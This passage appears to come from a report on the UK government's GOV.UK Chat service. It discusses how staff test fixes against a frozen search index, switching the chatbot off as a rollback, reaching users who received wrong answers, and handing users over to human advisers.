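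GDS also has a frozen copy of its search index for testing, as its *govuk-chat* documentation shows. The live pages change every day, so a fixed index helps staff check a repair. They can ask the same questions before and after it and be fairly sure that a different answer came from the new software, not from an edited page. They should repeat ordinary questions as well as the attack, since a stricter guardrail may start to block honest users.

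Turning the chatbot off is also a form of rollback, and a fairly easy one in Britain. People can still search GOV.UK, and at the launch the government said in *Millions to get faster easier access to government support* that its helplines would remain open. An agency that had closed its telephone line to save money would find it much harder to turn its chatbot off.

Stopping the fault does not help people who have already acted on a wrong answer, and they may be difficult to notify. Which? reports that the service stores conversations separately from the identities people use to sign in. This protects users' privacy but may prevent GDS from contacting those affected. Users can see their own conversations for 90 days, so a correction in the app might reach some of them.

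GOV.UK Chat cannot yet pass a user to a member of staff. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, and GDS plans to eventually connect users to the right department from the same chat window. Until then, a user who doubts an answer has to read the linked page or find a telephone number.

Handing a user over to a human adviser can catch mistakes that automated checks miss, because the adviser may know the rule or ask about a detail the user left out. In October 2026, New York's Mamdani administration proposed a rule that would require businesses to disclose their automated customer service systems and let customers speak to a person instead (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Businesses would also have to avoid giving customers irrelevant or incorrect information.

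An adviser who takes over from the chatbot needs to see what it has already told the user. Without that record, the adviser could give the correct deadline and never learn that the chatbot had given a wrong one. The wrong answer would then go uncorrected for everyone else who asked.
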